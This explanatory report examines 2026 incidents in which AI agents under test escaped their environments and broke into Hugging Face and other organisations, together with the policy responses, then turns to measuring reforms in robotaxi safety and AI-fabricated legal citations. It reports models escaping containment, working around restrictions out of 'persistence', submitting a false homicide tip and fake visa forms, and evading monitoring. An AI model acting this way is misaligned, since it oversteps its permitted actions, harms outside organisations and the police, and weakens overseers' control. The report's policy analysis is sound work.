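*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Digital Spirits, compares three break-ins that involved similar technology. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages, and Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. By the new year, attention to the subject had largely faded.

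American policymakers barely reacted to a series of AI-assisted break-ins in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about 75% of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. In May, the security company Dragos reported that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a breach of a Mexican water utility and, without being asked, had identified the systems that control physical equipment as a target.

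Humans had started both of these campaigns, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model when the agents left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Meta disclosed another case on 6 August.

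Most of the agents in these summer cases were being tested, not deployed. No customer was using them, and the companies had meant to keep most of them away from real targets. The break-ins are therefore better evidence of how AI companies run tests than of how often a customer's agent misbehaves.

| | Espionage campaign | Mexican agencies | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose to attack | Chinese state hackers | A human attacker | AI agents under test |
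| Known harm | Several successful intrusions | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Access to limited non-public data |
| Who gave it publicity | Anthropic | Lesser-known security firms | OpenAI |
| First American response | One hearing, shared with other subjects | Almost none | Letters from House leaders and 15 state attorneys general |

In letters sent to OpenAI on 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

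### Why Hugging Face drew the strongest response

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July break-ins drew attention partly because the companies themselves stressed their importance. When a Claude model got out of its test environment in April and posted on public web pages, Anthropic described this deep in a 244-page document. The security company Sysdig reported on 1 July that it had found the first ransomware attacker to automate a whole attack with AI, but only specialist outlets covered the report. Anthropic issued a prominent alert about the espionage campaign but never did so for the Mexican breaches.

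The espionage campaign is the main problem for this explanation. Anthropic publicised it heavily and newspapers put it on their front pages, yet Congress did little. A company's publicity can win attention for a few weeks without leading to action. Companies are also likely to give the most publicity to the events they consider most serious, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the event.

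Novelty explains some of the difference. According to the essay, OpenAI's model showed more serious hacking ability than Anthropic's models had. But a model had already left its test environment in April, so the basic behaviour was new only to people who had missed the earlier report, probably including most legislators.

An identifiable victim was also not enough to prompt government action, since there were nine in the Mexico case. Hugging Face may have mattered more to American officials because it was an American company that many people in technology knew. Autonomy alone does not explain the difference either, since the automated ransomware attack drew almost no response.

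The most convincing explanation is that the agents' autonomy changed whom officials could blame. Officials could blame China for the espionage campaign and a criminal for the Mexican breaches. At Hugging Face there was no human attacker, so responsibility fell on OpenAI, which had built and tested the agents. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental system without "reasonable controls or oversight". They could demand answers from an American company much more easily than from a Chinese hacking group. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta soon afterwards also made it harder to dismiss the event as one company's mistake.

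Three or four events that differ in so many ways cannot settle the question, but a later incident gives some support to Elmore's view. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent a false homicide tip to the police. The tip did almost no harm, but the White House issued demands to the whole industry within about a week of the disclosure. By then, officials had spent two months discussing uncontrolled agents and knew how to interpret another case. They also had a more direct reason to care, because Anthropic's models had used government websites.

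### How far the responses had got

By early December 2026, companies and governments had announced many changes, but outsiders had tested few of them. In this table, "promised" means announced or proposed but not yet carried out.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stronger containment of agents | In force since training resumed on 1 October | By OpenAI's own agents |
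| OpenAI's repairs after an outside review | In force, by OpenAI's account | Reviewers had not verified them in October |
| Anthropic's extra check on automated tests | In force, by Anthropic's account | No known outside test |
| White House accord | Promised, with deadlines from 31 December | None yet |
| White House demand for immediate reports | In force, with no stated penalty | None yet |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August | First test under way |
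| Bills in Congress | Promised | None |

### Pauses and outside evaluators

OpenAI paused the development of its models twice in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October.

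The exercise found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, but OpenAI designed the test, judged the results and decided when to resume. The September incident also came after the company had paused once and tightened its controls, so its judgement that the problem was under control deserves some caution.

Outside evaluators provided a partial check. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that outside access is useful because it helps a company find weaknesses it needs to fix.

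OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found in a broad review begun after the Hugging Face attack. The incidents that reached the news were therefore a small part of the total, but the count does not show how serious the others were.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it morally binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies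 to regulating them.

The accord had no public deadlines at first. On 3 December, the companies met officials and agreed on some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

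The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which directly addresses the break-ins. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and the auditor will work for the company it audits. The accord will be easier to judge once outsiders know what the auditors may examine and whether anyone will publish their findings.

### A false tip and a demand for reports

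Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The force's first public dispute was over a form on a police website.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not forbid submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

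Anthropic found the false homicide tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It ended the test process and added a check for future tests (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026)). Its public report also covered forms that a model had submitted to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely (Anderson's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported that other cases included fictitious visa applications on the State Department's website, and that officials processed none of them.

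The Super Intelligence Force responded that every AI developer must report security incidents immediately, repair the damage and cooperate with the police. It told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But its statement included no penalty for a late report.

A rule requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they discover them would have made little difference in Philadelphia. The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover it and another nine to report it. To make companies discover such incidents sooner, the government would have to require them to monitor their agents' actions on live websites, or to keep tests off those websites unless a person is watching.

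The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and concentrate on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. That focus fits the espionage campaign and the Mexican breaches better than the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody had misused the agents.

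### Europe's information requests

The European Union already had a law and an agency to enforce it. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. Later that month, it sent general questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Commission's AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

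Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some say it applies only to models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a broader interpretation from a Commission official, who said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened at Hugging Face. If a court rejected that view, a developer could avoid some duties for its most dangerous experiments because it had not yet sold the model.

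Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings by the end of the year or in January. They suggested another legal argument, that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies to its requests. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but the requests do not mean the Commission has found a violation.

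### Bills in Congress

Congress did not lack proposals. Senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill in September, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, and others wanted mandatory "kill switches" for powerful models. The main ideas would work in different ways:

- **Liability.** Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It addresses a gap that Hugging Face exposed, because hacking laws generally punish intentional access and nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack.
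- **Duty of care.** Some senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). This would apply before an accident.
- **Court orders.** Anthropic circulated a draft under which a federal judge could block a model at the Commerce Department's request.
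- **Prohibition.** Senator Bernie Sanders proposed prison terms of 20 years for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths. The known harm from the 2026 break-ins is far below that scale, although officials could cite them as evidence that a model might escape its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which House members had introduced that summer (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

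As of mid-October, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections. Politics was the main obstacle. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". The administration could adopt the accord and the demand for reports without Congress and without giving up its preference for self-regulation.

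Birkland's account explains the first months well, when the break-ins mobilised attorneys general, senators and a nonprofit that sued OpenAI. Kingdon's account better explains why Europe could use existing law while Washington settled for promises. But it is too soon to call the American effort a failure, since the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill took 17 months and only about five have passed since the Hugging Face attack. The politics may also be changing, as voters made their unfavourable view of AI clear in the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

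The American government could also act forcefully without a new law. In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, it had made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the weak measures that autumn were partly a choice.

### Warning shots or badly run tests?

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Dublin on 14 October that the hacking incidents were "early warning shots". He said systems were not yet powerful enough to do major harm but could be within a couple of years. He wanted an international standards body and a certification process that could change with the technology. At the same event, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said some in the industry had an "allergy" to regulation that they needed to overcome (The Indian Express (2026)). Both men work for large companies that could afford certification more easily than small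 competitors, but the rules they called for would also bind those companies.

A more sceptical reading is that these incidents were mainly badly run tests. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, so it is unsurprising that they did. 刘 (2026) points out in *谷歌首席科学家警告*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that many of the incidents arose in test environments and do not show that AI can carry out uncontrolled attacks on its own. On this reading, companies need better barriers around tests and clearer instructions. The false tip fits this view fairly well, because Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms.

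Faulty tests are unlikely to be the whole problem, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed break-ins, and OpenAI had another incident in September. If the tests alone were at fault, companies with different test arrangements should rarely have the same trouble, and the incidents should stop once the tests are repaired. In its October report, Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This tendency belongs to the model, so a customer's agent could have it too.

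The evidence therefore favours Hassabis's reading. The weak barriers and the shared cause are well documented, but the grave harm is still a forecast. Nobody outside the companies knows how often agents in deployment behave this way. Deployed agents usually have more ordinary tasks than agents in a hacking test, but they may also have access to a customer's email, files or bank account.

### Acting too late or badly

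Some of the people who most fear AI think governments should not wait for a clearer warning, because it may come too late or never. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. If he is right, a law that took as long to pass as the one after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill would pass in December 2027, after the danger he describes. His forecast is far from certain, but the comparison shows why supporters of early action want proposals ready before the next failure.

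Governments can also respond quickly but badly. They might concentrate on foreign hackers when the agents belong to American companies, or spend more on AI for defence without improving how companies contain their AI systems. People who consider the risk small worry instead that the public will overreact, as they believe it has to robotaxi crashes, and lose the benefits of useful systems. Rules that apply only to agents with access to outside systems would preserve more of those benefits, but they would not satisfy people who think the underlying models are too dangerous to build.

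Engineers can learn from these failures even if legislators do nothing. Other developers can try to reproduce a real incident and test their own safeguards, but only if companies publish enough detail. Anthropic's October report described several incidents but did not give details of every agency involved, and OpenAI sent most of its more than 100 notices to the affected organisations, not to the public.

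## How to measure whether a reform worked

Counting failures before and after a reform, which is how people usually judge it, can mislead because the count can fall when nothing has improved or rise despite a great deal of improvement.

### Why a raw count misleads

Crashes can increase even after a reform that worked, most often because use grows. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites company figures showing that Waymo's cars drove about 70,000 miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. The cars could have had a hundredth as many crashes per mile in 2024 and still crashed more often in total.

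Changes in reporting rules can also affect the number of reported crashes. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged 78% of them too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. NHTSA's 2025 amendment, which dropped some minor crashes, could therefore cut the total sharply even if safety didn't change. Publicity can raise the number of reported cases. After a television station showed a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta, other school districts had a reason to search their own bus cameras for more cases.

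An ordinary period often follows a bad one even without reform. Suppose a company runs robotaxis in 12 cities, and its cars commit an average of four traffic violations a month in each city. By chance alone, the worst city in any month will typically have seven or eight. If the company updates the software there, violations will probably fall by almost half the next month, even if the update does nothing. Regulators and companies tend to act after the worst periods, so their reforms often look more effective than they are.

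### A worked example

Suppose a fleet commits 20 violations in the 10 million miles before an update and 25 in the 20 million miles after it. The count has risen by 25%, but the rate has fallen by 37.5%, from 2 violations per million miles to 1.25.

Chance could account for some or all of that. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. The usual approximation uses logarithms:

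1. The natural logarithm of 0.625 is −0.47.
2. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves that figure, is √(1/20 + 1/25) = 0.30.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −1.06 to 0.12.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives ratios from 0.35 to 1.13.

This range includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no change. The data are compatible with an update that prevented almost two-thirds of violations, but also with one that made them 13% more frequent. Neither the company nor its critics can use these data to show whether the update worked.

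More driving after the update is of limited help, because the 20 earlier violations give only an imprecise estimate of the old rate, and later driving cannot improve it. At the new rate, the fleet would need about 107 million miles after the update before the interval excluded 1. A larger effect would show up much sooner. If the cars had committed only 10 violations in the 20 million miles after the update, the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.53.

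The calculation also assumes that violations happen independently. When three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone in November 2026, the three entries were closer to one failure than to three. Clusters like this make the real uncertainty larger than the calculated uncertainty.

### What a sound test needs

In a sound test, evaluators define the failure before they look at the results. Otherwise a company can choose whichever definition shows an improvement, and its critics can choose another, as in the dispute over Waymo's school-bus remedy. Evaluators also need exposure data in a suitable unit. Miles driven work for crashes in general, but the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered is better for failures involving school buses.

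A comparison group helps separate the effect of the reform from other changes at the same time. If violations fall equally in cars with and without an update, the cause is probably something other than the update, such as a school holiday. A company could create such a group by updating a random half of its fleet, although it would be hard to justify withholding a fix for a dangerous fault. A gradual rollout provides a rougher comparison with less risk. Waymo installed its school-bus fix over 12 days, probably too short a time to record many violations.

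Testers should also look for failures the reform moved elsewhere. Grok's account refused most requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards. A robotaxi that stops for every large yellow vehicle as if it were a school bus might pass fewer stopped buses but get hit from behind more often.

Someone other than the company should run the test, or at least be able to repeat it using the original data. No published evaluation of the Tesla, Waymo or OpenAI reforms appears to meet all of these conditions. NHTSA's query into the Autopilot recall comes closest, but the agency has not published a conclusion.

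### Six phases borrowed from public health

Most AI products lack good exposure data. Epidemiologists have a similar problem early in an outbreak, when they must advise governments without knowing how many people are infected or how many cases doctors miss. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing the epidemiologists' solution. Experts would decide which of six phases a type of AI incident has reached, rather than estimate an exact rate.

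| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody has looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with less harm |
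| Rare, mitigated | Controls work, and incidents are infrequent and mild |

A successful reform would move a type of incident down the table from the third or fourth row. If the controls stopped working, that type of incident could move back up.

The first attempt to assign phases was automated. It compared 75 incidents involving automated vehicles from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with the collision reports that companies testing in California must file with the DMV. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.123). A program that sorted each month into a phase gave the same answer for both series 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database recorded no incidents in more than half of the months, and the program detected no change in it from Cruise's suspension in 2023.

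This is good evidence against reading trends from press reports. But part of the mismatch arises because the database included crashes of supervised Teslas and incidents outside California, which the DMV's reports didn't cover.

Abraham and colleagues then argue that informed people can do better than the program. From press accounts, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023 as the turning points. By their own account, these are changes in how many robotaxis were on the road, not in how safely they drove. They had already analysed the DMV's data, so this was not a blind test. Their reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, but Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars more dangerous around school buses.

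The DMV's mileage figures allowed the researchers to calculate the incident rate more directly. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The researchers take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274), so it doesn't establish that the cars became safer.

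Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers instead counted how many GitHub users had bookmarked eight popular programs for making them. They found a significant drop in incidents after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but no such drop after later government measures such as the EU's AI Act. They conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them. That is plausible, but their data had almost no incidents before 2023, so a handful of cases could have produced the apparent drop in 2020.

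### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Waymo offers the best chance of a proper comparison because it publishes its mileage. Other robotaxi companies release little or no mileage data, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed paper behind Waymo's safety claims. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. The outcomes include any reported injury, a serious injury or death, and an airbag going off. The paper compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, calculated from police reports and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

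Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts only its own car and that car's miles, so the human figure must also be per vehicle. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash figure for human drivers would make robotaxis look much worse by comparison.

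An IIHS study provides a check from outside the company, though it is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, and relies on Waymo for the mileage. Three IIHS researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. If no two of them agreed, they settled the case by discussion. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

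The figures are much less certain when broken down by city or crash type. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, which puts its rate at 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. That range is compatible with anything from a large improvement to a serious problem. No Waymo crash in the study killed anyone, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had none about a third of the time.

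The choice of benchmark also matters more than the headline figures suggest. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, its estimate would still be about 4.6, so most of the gap must come from other choices, such as the area covered. Against its own benchmark, Waymo reduced injury crashes in the city by 90%, while the figures from Teoh and colleagues imply a 76% reduction. Both show a large benefit, but its exact size is uncertain.

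Other criticisms limit how far the results apply:

- **Empty cars.** About half the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure.
- **Easy conditions.** Neither comparison covers freeways or cities with much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
- **An undemanding standard.** The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe".

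*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) provides some evidence about the other companies without using mileage, by examining what kinds of crash robotaxis have. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In rear-end collisions that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the robotaxi was the car behind about one-eighth as often as it was the car in front. These results don't measure how often robotaxis crash.

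Jang also shows why it matters who writes the reports. He used a language model to classify the companies' descriptions of their crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. It had followed the companies' wording, despite instructions to rely on the points of contact.

### A good average and a repeated failure

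Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said the IIHS study shows that these cars should be judged on millions of miles of data, not on "a single viral video" (Smart Cities Dive). He is right about judging whether robotaxis are safer overall, but a single video can expose a particular defect, as one did with Waymo's school-bus fault.

A fleet with a low average injury rate can keep making the same dangerous mistake, because the average hides rare failures. If a fleet drove 4 million miles a week at Waymo's published injury rate, it would have about 2.7 injury crashes a week, while human drivers would have 15 over the same distance. With a fault that caused one more injury crash a month, the fleet would have 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. That change would be easy to miss, but fixing the fault would prevent 12 injury crashes a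 year.

Waymo's comparison covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touches its car, so the average leaves out some failures, including the times its cars passed school buses and the incidents in freeway work zones.

Regulators can use the average to judge whether replacing human drivers with robotaxis saves lives, but to find out whether a remedy worked, they have to count how often the failure it was supposed to prevent occurs.

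### Fabricated legal citations

Waymo can correct a fault in every car with one update, but a reform that requires users to change depends on thousands of people hearing a warning and acting on it. Lawyers got an early warning from *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A federal judge in New York fined them $5,000 in June 2023, and newspapers around the world covered the story. The programmer Willison (2025) expected the case to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called that expectation naive.

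Lawyers already had a duty to check what they signed, but some courts added specific rules. Within days of the first news reports about *Mata*, federal judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any text written by AI. A state court rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires anyone filing a document to verify that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

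The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-generated fabrications. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives an early total, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives a year-end total, and Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor, gives the latest.

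| Date | Total cases | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 | |
| Late December 2025 | 712 | about 84 |
| Late May 2026 | 1,522 | about 163 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 150 |

A running total can only rise, so the last column is more informative. Additions roughly doubled in early 2026 and then levelled off. The levelling off could mean that lawyers were becoming more careful, courts were less busy over the summer, or contributors were sending in fewer old cases.

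The database also misses fabrications that nobody caught, because Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It depends on volunteers, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and its fame probably attracts more of them. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know to look for fake citations.

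The warning was unlikely to reach many of the people involved. Of the 50 newest cases on Charlotin's page in late May 2026, 30 involved people representing themselves. Bar associations don't train these people and cannot discipline them.

But some lawyers knew the risks of unverified AI and relied on it anyway. In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner had published an article about those risks, and another court had already sanctioned her for the same thing. The firm had once required its leaders to approve any use of AI in briefs, then replaced that rule with an instruction to review the output carefully. In the New York court that had decided *Mata*, a lawyer cited nonexistent cases in three filings, two of them after the judge had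 challenged him about the first. He had run his brief through three rounds of AI checks without reading the cases himself. His client lost by default, and the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs (Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026)).

These cases show that a warning was not enough for some lawyers, but not how many it helped, because no database records a lawyer who read about *Mata* and checked her citations. Measuring the effect also requires knowing how often people use AI to write court documents, and that figure is missing. Suppose that AI helped to write 2% of filings in 2023 and 40% in 2026, and that the share of all filings with a fake citation rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Judges would see fake citations ten times as often, even though lawyers had become more careful and the risk per AI-assisted filing had halved, from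 1 in 200 to 1 in 400.

Courts could find out which of these things has happened, since they hold all the documents. Each year, they could draw a random sample of filings, check whether every cited case exists, and ask the people who filed them whether they used AI. Comparing samples from courts with a certification rule and similar courts without one would also show whether the rule makes a difference.
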